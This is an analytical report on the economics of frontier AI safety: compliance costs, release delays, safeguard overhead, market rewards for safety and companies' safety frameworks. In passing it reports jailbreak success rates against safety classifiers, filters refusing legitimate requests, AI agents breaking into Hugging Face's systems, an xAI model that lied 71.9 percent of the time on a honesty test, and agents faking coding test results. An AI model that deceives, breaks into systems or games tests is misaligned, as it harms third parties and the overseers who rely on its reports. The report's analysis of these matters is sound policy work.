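Estimates of what this kind of paperwork costs are rough, and the people who make them often have an interest in the answer. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours by 15 and got 333 per company, or about two months of one person's full-time work. That is the lowest average the department's numbers allow. If the rule had covered only five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

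Trade associations objected that 5,000 hours was much too low. They represent businesses that would rather not file reports, but a department proposing a rule also has a reason to understate the burden. The highest figure Rinehart cites came from the head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and doesn't build frontier models, who guessed that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

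Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours the first year of complying with the federal rule would take. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart takes these results, and similar ones for two California privacy rules, as a sign that official estimates are too low. The evidence for the federal rule is thin, because one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was close to it. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart mentions a 2018 government review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

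Which estimate is right hardly matters for a frontier company. The heavier duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the highest estimate, $815,500, is 0.16 percent of that. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is less than 0.01 percent. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, that company would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on it.

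Some published estimates for the EU look much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The paper argues for automating compliance, and high estimates for manual compliance strengthen its case. The estimates also cover AI systems in general, such as a program a bank might use to assess loans, and the percentage doesn't apply to frontier models. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, 17 percent would be $170 million, but the cost of writing a risk report doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training. The €400,000 figure is probably closer to the right order of magnitude for the documents alone.

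Investors have complained about the state laws too. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, "require complex, costly administrative processes". The piece appeared before California enacted its law and before New York amended its own. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, October 2026), a report from Rinehart's own think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

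The cost is low partly because the companies were already doing much of the work. California's legislature noted in the law that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) draw a lesson for Britain from this in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, arguing that a government can set high standards without driving innovation abroad if its rules build on what companies already do.

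The estimates for reporting leave out the cost of the safety work that the reports describe. A company whose framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons has to pay for those tests, because AGORA's text of the California law requires companies to keep the promises in their frameworks. The law therefore costs a company more if its framework is more ambitious, which gives companies a reason to promise less. However, a company whose framework looks weak next to its rivals' may have to explain why.

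### What safeguards do to the product

Customers never see most compliance work, but they notice safeguards that get in their way. Many developers put filters around their most capable models. A typical filter is a second, smaller AI model that checks the user's requests and the main model's replies, and stops the exchange if it seems to be heading towards something dangerous, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. These checks use computing power, and false alarms block people with legitimate questions.

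Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the company's safety filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that added only about 1 percent to computing costs and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000. Much of the saving came from checking every exchange with a filter that uses very little computing and sending only the suspicious ones to one that uses more.

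If a company spends half its revenue on computing to serve customers, the first version of the filters would cost it nearly 12 cents of every dollar it earned, money a competitor without filters could spend on lower prices. The second version would cost half a cent. These figures are based on Anthropic's own numbers, and the company would like others to believe that safeguards are affordable. But it also published the unflattering numbers from 2025, and engineers at other companies can check whether a two-stage design saves them as much.

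An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. A filter for biological weapons may often block virologists while rarely affecting accountants, and laboratories are customers that AI companies would like to have. Cybersecurity is probably harder still, since someone fixing a flaw in a program often needs the same information as someone exploiting it. When a government or company worries about a model's skill at cyberattacks, as both did in 2026, the filters that would reassure them may be the ones that paying customers like least.

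### What a month's wait costs

Better engineering can reduce the cost of a filter but not the length of a waiting period. The best-known waiting period for a frontier company is the voluntary review of up to 30 days in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. Under the White House's text of the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. Developers can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. Although participation is optional, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review.

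If AI progress is steady, a 30-day delay gives the frontier time to advance by roughly 21 percent, as measured by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) in *d* days, and 2^(30/110) is about 1.21.

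Imagine that a company has just finished a model that can do tasks of 20 hours, level with the best of its rivals. If it releases the model at once, it is level with them. If it waits 30 days alone and its rivals keep to the trend, customers will by then be able to buy a model that can do tasks of about 24 hours. The cost of the same wait depends on how fast the field is moving:

| Length of delay | Growth if progress were half as fast | Growth at METR's rate | Growth if progress were twice as fast |
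|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 30 days | 10% | 21% | 46% |
| 90 days | 33% | 77% | 212% |

Compared with the 30-day wait in the final order, the 14 days that some industry officials wanted would have cost less than half as much, and the 90 days in the draft more than three times as much. The table also shows why companies may find it harder to wait as AI progress speeds up, even though governments would most want time to test then. A rule that seemed harmless when lawmakers wrote it could become expensive within a year.

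For most companies, 21 percent is probably too high, because a developer has other work to do before a release, such as running its own tests, preparing its data centers and writing the system card. If 20 of the government's 30 days overlap with this work, the release is delayed by ten days and the loss is about 7 percent. As in the first section's example, the relative loss disappears if rivals wait too.

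The review may, however, delay a public release by more than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the review comes before a company shares the model with its trusted partners, and that public release usually follows that partner phase. A company that had planned a partner phase anyway loses no more than the 30 days, but one that would have released the model straight to the public could lose considerably more.

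Time horizons also measure capability, which is only part of competitive position. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model won't replace it because a rival's is 21 percent better for a few weeks. But a company that attracts customers mainly by having the best model could suffer disproportionately from a 21 percent gap. In the earlier example, where the nearest rival was 60 days behind, the same 30-day wait halved the company's time in the lead.

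If a new model would raise a company's annual revenue of $10 billion by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost it about $82 million in sales. That is a hundred times the highest estimate of the annual cost of reporting, and 82 times the largest fine California can impose for one violation. On these numbers, a company that had promised in its framework to hold back a dangerous model could save money by breaking the promise and paying the fine, though the risk of lawsuits and harm to its reputation might still deter it.

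### The delays of summer 2026

Government restrictions disrupted access to two companies' models in 2026, though neither case was a clean test of the 30-day review. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* identifies cyberattacks as the concern in both cases and places the two interventions within the same five weeks.

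OpenAI's customers had to wait for something new but could keep using the models they already had, while Anthropic's customers lost access to models that some of them may have built products on. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web gives a figure for lost sales in either case, but a hypothetical example suggests how large the loss from a suspension could be. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year, half of it from two models, would have about $290 million at risk if it had to withdraw both for three weeks. It would lose less if customers made do with its older models, and could lose more if they moved to a rival and stayed there.

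Despite the suspension, Anthropic was able to list its shares in November. This is weak evidence that a leading AI company can survive an interruption of a few weeks. It doesn't show that the interruption cost Anthropic little, since nobody knows how the company would have done without it. The suspension may also have done less damage because OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was under restrictions and couldn't sell its own newest model freely for part of the summer. If only one of the two had been restricted, customers who wanted the most capable model could easily have switched to the other.

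The summer's events also added uncertainty, which the executive order might reduce. Nolan wrote that the administration had been restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. A company can plan for a 30-day review by starting it early and doing other work in the meantime, but it can't plan this way for a restriction that arrives without notice and has no fixed end. For a company deciding when to rent data centers or what to promise its customers, a predictable delay of a month may well cost less than an unpredictable delay of two weeks.

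### How the cost grows with the demand

Of the obligations described in the first section, disclosure is the only one whose cost is clearly small. A frontier company can publish its framework, report incidents and pay for New York's register by itself without any visible effect on its competitive position. Audits and outside testing cost more because they take up the time of people who could be working on the next model, but their cost still depends mostly on how long they delay a release. A government power to block releases could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but only when officials use it. The total depends on how often they block releases and for how long, and two episodes in one summer are too few to estimate either.

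A speed limit is different because it delays work on the next model as well as the release of the current one. The delays then add up, as in the extreme case in the first section, and METR's trend gives an idea of how much less capable a company's models could be as a result.

Suppose two companies each finish a new model every 120 days, and their models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. One company then starts pausing after each model and, in the worst case, makes no progress during the pause. After a year of 14-day pauses, the time horizon of its rival's models would be 27 percent longer than that of its own. With 60-day pauses it would be 2.2 times as long, and with 90-day pauses 2.7 times as long. After two years of 90-day pauses, it would be about seven times as long.

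The real losses would be smaller than this worst case. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, researchers can keep working with older models, so their loss depends on how much better the new model is at the work. As AI does more of the research, the losses from a pause should move closer to the worst case.

Anthropic's choices fit these numbers quite well. It has voluntarily accepted the short wait, and can probably make up for it in other ways. Amodei wants the longer wait of 60 to 90 days to be required by a law that also binds Anthropic's rivals.

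## Whether customers, staff and investors reward safety

A careful company could recover some of its losses from a delay if its caution attracted customers, researchers or investors that its rivals couldn't get. The race-to-the-top view is right only if those rewards are large. How large they can be depends partly on whom a precaution protects.

### Safety for the buyer and for everyone else

A law firm that buys access to an AI model wants it to cite real cases, keep clients' documents private and leave the firm's files intact. The firm suffers if the model fails at any of this, so it has a reason to pay more for one that fails less often. Other precautions protect third parties. A filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, does nothing for the law firm in particular and may occasionally block a legitimate question. The firm's partners might approve of the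 filter, but they would be just as safe if other customers paid for it.

People who argue that safety sells often overlook that AI failures can harm people who aren't the company's customers. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that testing would make Americans trust AI and therefore use it more, as it does for planes and food. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. But airline passengers would themselves suffer in a crash, whereas Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems.

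Some precautions protect both customers and outsiders. An AI agent that stays within its instructions is less likely to wreck its owner's database or attack a stranger's. A company can charge its customers for that protection, and outsiders benefit without paying.

### What business buyers say they want

The most encouraging survey result for the race-to-the-top view comes from 2024, when Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked organisations why they had switched language models. In an extract that Willison (2024) posted, 46 percent named security and safety, 44 percent named price and 42 percent named performance.

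A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61 percent gave performance as a reason to switch providers, 36 percent price, and 22 percent security and compliance. The 2024 and 2025 categories may not match exactly, so the drop in security and compliance from 46 percent to 22 percent is not a reliable trend. Only 11 percent of the 2025 respondents had changed vendor in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing vendor.

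Neither result shows whether buyers want to protect the public or only their own data, but other surveys suggest they are mostly thinking of their own data. When The Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they chose AI vendors, 51 percent named data handling and privacy controls, one point behind technical expertise. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that about 80 percent of the large companies they surveyed were comfortable using models hosted by the developers themselves, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. They treat this as a sign of trust, but a company can trust OpenAI with its documents without having any opinion on how OpenAI tests its models for biological weapons risks.

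Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives and attributed Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, which 75 percent of its customers were using. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, also concluded that performance drives buyers' decisions. Their agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible because the two firms have invested in competing companies, though neither surveyed a random sample. Buyers who prefer a safer developer can also switch easily, since 81 percent of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were already using or testing three or more families of models.

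Buyers' trust may also have little to do with safeguards. In the survey behind SAS's *Study*, 48 percent of respondents had "complete trust" in generative AI and only 18 percent in traditional AI. Traditional AI is usually more predictable, so people may trust the kind that impresses them most or that they use most often.

### How companies' growth compares with their safety grades

Another way to test whether customers reward safety is to look at what they buy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to grade developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year, partly to pressure companies through their reputations. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, safety frameworks and openness with the public.

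Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, records which AI companies its customers pay. The table combines the July grades with Ramp's October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

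| Company | Grade in July 2026 | Grade in winter 2025 | Businesses paying it in October 2026 | Change from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 44.8% | up 1.1 points |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 40.6% | none |
| SpaceXAI | F | D | 6.3% | up 2.2 points |

The company with the best grade has the most customers, as expected under the race-to-the-top view. But SpaceXAI, which has a failing grade, gained twice as many new customers in October as the company at the top, and its share grew by more than half in one month. Ramp (2026) ranked Anthropic first among fast-growing software companies, with growth of 142 percent in a year. SpaceXAI was fourth with 115 percent, and OpenAI was thirteenth. SpaceXAI's percentages overstate its success, because a company with few customers can double their number more easily than one that already sells to almost half the market. Even so, its fall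 from a D to an F did not visibly slow its growth.

Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Ramp's figures also have limits. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts any business that made a payment during the month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Ranking the two companies by growth in spending reverses their order, because businesses' spending on the use of OpenAI's models rose 2.1 percent in October, while their spending on the use of Anthropic's rose 0.5 percent.

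The grades are also a poor measure of what a buyer experiences. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of the summer's break-ins became public. Much of the grade depends on governance and plans for controlling far more capable AI, which a business may never notice when it uses a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a score doesn't certify that a model performs safely in production. So even if grades and sales had been unrelated, buyers might still have been rewarding the kinds of safety they could see.

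### Is it the safety or the model?

Even if sales matched grades perfectly, that would not prove that customers were paying for safety, because Anthropic may simply make better models. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, Rolfes (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 completed a typical business task for about $2.56 and judged it the best model for the money, despite its high list price. Kharazian similarly attributes SpaceXAI's growth to its coding product, its popular agent and its large supply of computing power. These factors could explain both companies' success even if customers did not care about safety.

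High sales could also lead to better safety grades, because a company that sells a lot can afford more safety researchers and longer reports.

Comparing companies whose models are equally good can understate the reward for safety, because safety research may be part of what made a model good. Suppose methods for keeping an agent honest also stop it from faking the results of its coding tests. Customers would then buy the model for its reliability, but a comparison of equally reliable models would not count those sales as a reward for safety.

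An experiment could separate these effects. A reseller could offer businesses two models with the same price and the same results on the buyers' own tasks, and show a random half of the buyers the developers' safety records. If the safer developer's model was chosen by 50 percent of the buyers who didn't see the records and 56 percent of those who did, showing the records would have raised its share by six points.

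The reseller could then raise the safer developer's price for the informed buyers until only half of them chose it. If that took an increase of 3 percent, safety is worth roughly 3 percent to a typical buyer. In the previous section's example, Anthropic's first filters cost nearly 12 cents of every dollar of revenue, and the later version cost half a cent. A 3 percent premium would pay for the later version but not the first.

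The reseller could test what kind of safety buyers value by showing some of them only the records on reliability and data protection, and others only the records on dangers to the public. Menlo's 2025 results and the Futurum survey suggest that the first group would respond more strongly, though this is a guess until the experiment is run. If it is right, a company would recover much of its spending on reliability but little of its spending on protecting the public.

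### What safety is worth in hiring

Amodei's argument that safety helps a company compete rests more on staff than on customers. He says that rivals respond "almost without fail" after a few recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic. But those recruits all accepted Anthropic's offer, and people who chose a rival for its pay or speed have no reason to tell Anthropic why.

Anthropic's staff were much more likely than OpenAI's or Google's to sign the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. This may be because people who worry about the speed of AI development prefer to work at Anthropic. But signers may also have started to worry after they joined, or found it easier to sign because their chief executive had.

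A reputation for safety could help an AI company recruit staff, but those who join for its caution may leave if they come to doubt it. The Associated Press reported that the September agreement among AI leaders followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned of AI's threat to humanity.

The most useful data would show which offer people took when two frontier companies made them offers, what pay each company offered, and whether the choices changed after one company copied a safety practice from the other. If candidates accept less money to work somewhere they consider safer, the difference in pay directly measures what the practice is worth.

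Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers whom rivals would pay an average of $1 million a year, and its reputation for safety lets it pay them 10 percent less. It saves $100 million a year. In the previous section's example, releasing a new model a month late cost a company about $82 million in sales. On these invented numbers, the savings would cover one such delay a year but not two. The benefit would be much larger if the company's reputation also attracted a few people who made its next model better, which is probably closer to what Amodei has in mind.

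### What investors have been told

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would delay its listing while it continued its safety work. If safety was the real reason, the company gave up an early chance to raise money from the public for the sake of that work. But companies postpone share offerings for many reasons, including weak markets and weak accounts, and safety is one of the more flattering reasons to give. The decision also doesn't show whether investors would have paid more for a safer OpenAI. If anything, it suggests that the company expected safety work to be easier without public shareholders.

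When Anthropic went public, it warned investors in its filing with the American securities regulator that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic repeats in the filing that it won't slow its development alone, and adds that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

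A company that expects investors to reward expensive caution has a reason to advertise it. Anthropic seems to have expected the opposite, or at least to have thought it wise to sound like a normal business. Its lawyers may have influenced that choice, since shareholders can sue over promises a company doesn't keep.

Investors may have limited power to object to a company's caution. Mowshowitz reports that a special share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic had also raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it did not need to please new investors to survive the next few months. The special share and the cash protect a cautious company from investors who dislike caution, but they don't show that investors favor it.

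Share prices could provide that evidence. In an event study, researchers compare how a company's shares moved on the day of some news with how they would normally have moved. If a developer's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market, and the market falls by 2 percent on the day of a safety incident, its shares should fall by 3 percent. If they fall by 7 percent, the incident probably accounts for the other 4 percentage points. For a company worth $500 billion, those 4 points are a loss of $20 billion, far more than most precautions would cost.

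It is hard to study whether investors reward safety because Anthropic has been listed only since November, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from businesses other than selling AI models. Kharazian wrote that investors had punished SpaceXAI after the Democrats' victory in the November elections because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. That reaction was to the company's political ties, though, and SpaceXAI had received its failing safety grade four months earlier.

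An event study also can't measure the full harm of an incident. A share price falls by what investors expect the company to lose in sales, fines and lawsuits. If an AI model injures people who can't sue or can't prove what caused their injuries, the shares may hardly move. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) made the related complaint that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected, because securities law exists mainly to inform investors.

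### When the customer wants fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare case in which a company kept a limit that protected third parties and a large customer objected. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the negotiations failed and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by defense contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

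The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

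Anthropic lost the contract. 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also pulled out of an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department.

These losses were small for a company of Anthropic's size. It reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), so the whole contract was worth a little over two days' revenue. The restrictions on contractors may have cost it more, since a defense company that can't use Claude for Pentagon work may prefer to use one rival's model for everything. A smaller developer with revenue of $400 million a year would have risked half of it on a contract this size, and might have given in.

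Any gains are harder to identify. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in May, a few months after the dispute became public, with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39. By October its lead had grown to more than four points. Some of the new customers may have admired its stand against the Pentagon. But Begeek says businesses choose between models on performance, price and restrictions on their data, and SpaceXAI gained customers quickly while seeking military work. The dispute shows that a large company can refuse an important customer and keep growing, but not that refusing helped.

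Anthropic's limits were meant to protect people who were not its customers, such as those the government might watch, and the paying customer wanted the limits removed. The limits did not satisfy the Index's reviewers either. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in that strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

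### Making companies pay for harm to others

If no buyer will pay to protect third parties, a law can make developers compensate the people they harm. Strict liability requires this even when the developer was not careless. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, Kahn (2026) reported growing interest in applying it to AI.

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the precaution saves it $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the precaution would save it $30 million a year more than it cost.

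This works only for accidents that a company could pay for. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover the accident in the example 13 times over, but a trillion-dollar accident would bankrupt the company well before it compensated everyone. After a catastrophe like the one Anthropic described to its investors, there might be nobody left to sue. Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself.

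## How single companies' safety promises have fared under competition

Customers rarely pay extra to protect strangers, so much of that protection depends on each company's own promises. Frontier AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and several have then had to choose between keeping one and releasing a model on time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

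Every version also dealt with what rivals might do:

| Version | Anthropic's promise | How rivals mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training or delay release when safeguards weren't ready | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
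| February 2026 (version 3) | No general promise to pause | Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

The condition in the last row comes from *TIME* magazine's report on the change. In 2023, only an emergency could excuse Anthropic from its rules. A year later, one careless competitor could excuse it, and since 2026 the promise to delay has applied only if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development.

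Anthropic staff gave two main reasons for version 3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was more worried about how the promise affected people's judgement. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks such policies).

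Tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results that someone has to interpret. Under Anthropic's old policy, the people interpreting them knew that one answer could stop the company's work for months. Karnofsky thinks this pressure was real, but doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under it.

Defenders of version 3 argue that a lone pause would have done little for safety because other companies would have kept building. They also point out that, under the new policy, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, asks outsiders to review them and sets out which precautions the whole industry would need to take. Critics reply that these measures produce information but never force the company to make a costly decision. Anthropic can still release a model that an evaluator says is too dangerous to release.

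Without an automatic pause, it is easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission commits the company to less. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on what Anthropic does after it finds a danger. So far it has sometimes slowed down without a rule requiring it to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents, and in November Anthropic disclosed its six-week delay. Those delays are evidence of Anthropic's good intentions, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it were months behind its competitors.

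In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard safety promises like this one once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models wouldn't tolerate lower returns. This explanation fits Anthropic less well now than in February, because by the time of its stock market filing the company no longer depended much on investors' approval. But falling behind OpenAI would still be a problem for Anthropic, however much money it had.

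Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic handled Senate Bill 53's requirement to follow a published framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet that requirement. This left the detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law, so Anthropic could drop the pause a few weeks later without justifying the change to California. A company that expects to revise its promises has an obvious reason to keep them out of a legal document, even if it makes them sincerely.

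### Arguing about what the rules cover

OpenAI, Google and xAI kept their frameworks, but Gallagher describes a case at each company where it seemed to do less than its framework required.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, though two outside critics who read it didn't find it so. OpenAI said the rule was meant only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test for.

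The same month, Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model, which is plausible but unproven.

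xAI set itself a numerical limit, which leaves less to argue about. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model lied 49 percent of the time.

These cases show how frameworks fail but not how often, because The Midas Project looks for broken promises and doesn't count the ones that companies keep. Each of the three companies argued that its rule didn't cover the model in question, and no outside body had the authority to reject that argument before release. None defended itself by pointing to a competitor's conduct.

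### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework does contain a clause that it could have used to point to a competitor. The April 2025 version applies if another developer produces a system with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI rigorously confirms this, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

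Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. It recommends some precautions to the whole industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do. It doesn't require Google to confirm what a particular rival has done.

Meta includes a similar idea in its definition of danger. According to the passages in *Common Elements*, Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already enabled the attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, so Meta could stay below its threshold without invoking an exception. xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI has little need for an exception.

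A company can have an honest reason to write clauses that let it relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop criminals from getting help with a weapon, and then a rival releases an equally capable model without filters. The criminals will switch to the rival's model, so OpenAI's filters will prevent very little while still costing money and blocking some legitimate users. Without such a clause, OpenAI would be committed to paying for them anyway, and a company is likely to abandon a promise altogether once it becomes pointless. On this reading, OpenAI's clause is better than silence because it states in advance when the company will change course and requires it to do so publicly.

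This reasoning works for misuse, where one unprotected model can replace another, but not for loss of control, where each company's model is a separate danger. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 2 percent chance of disastrously losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4 percent. If OpenAI's safeguards halve its own risk, the total falls to about 3 percent, and the safeguards help just as much if the rival is careless. Yet OpenAI's clause covers every category of danger in its framework, including AI that improves itself. The clause's condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from misusing it in such a case, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

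A more cynical reading of these clauses is that the promises never bound anyone. A safety promise matters most when a competitor is moving faster and taking more risks, which is when the clauses apply. If every careful company had such a clause, the least careful developer would influence the standards of all the others.

OpenAI's clause is more than an excuse to lower its safeguards, because the company also promised to announce any use of the clause and to remain safer than its rival. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards quietly, critics can point to the broken promise. Google's wording looks more like an excuse, since "may depend" could justify almost any change. Anthropic's clause hardly mattered in the end, because the company rewrote its policy instead of invoking the exception.

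### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, which it then began to carry out. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

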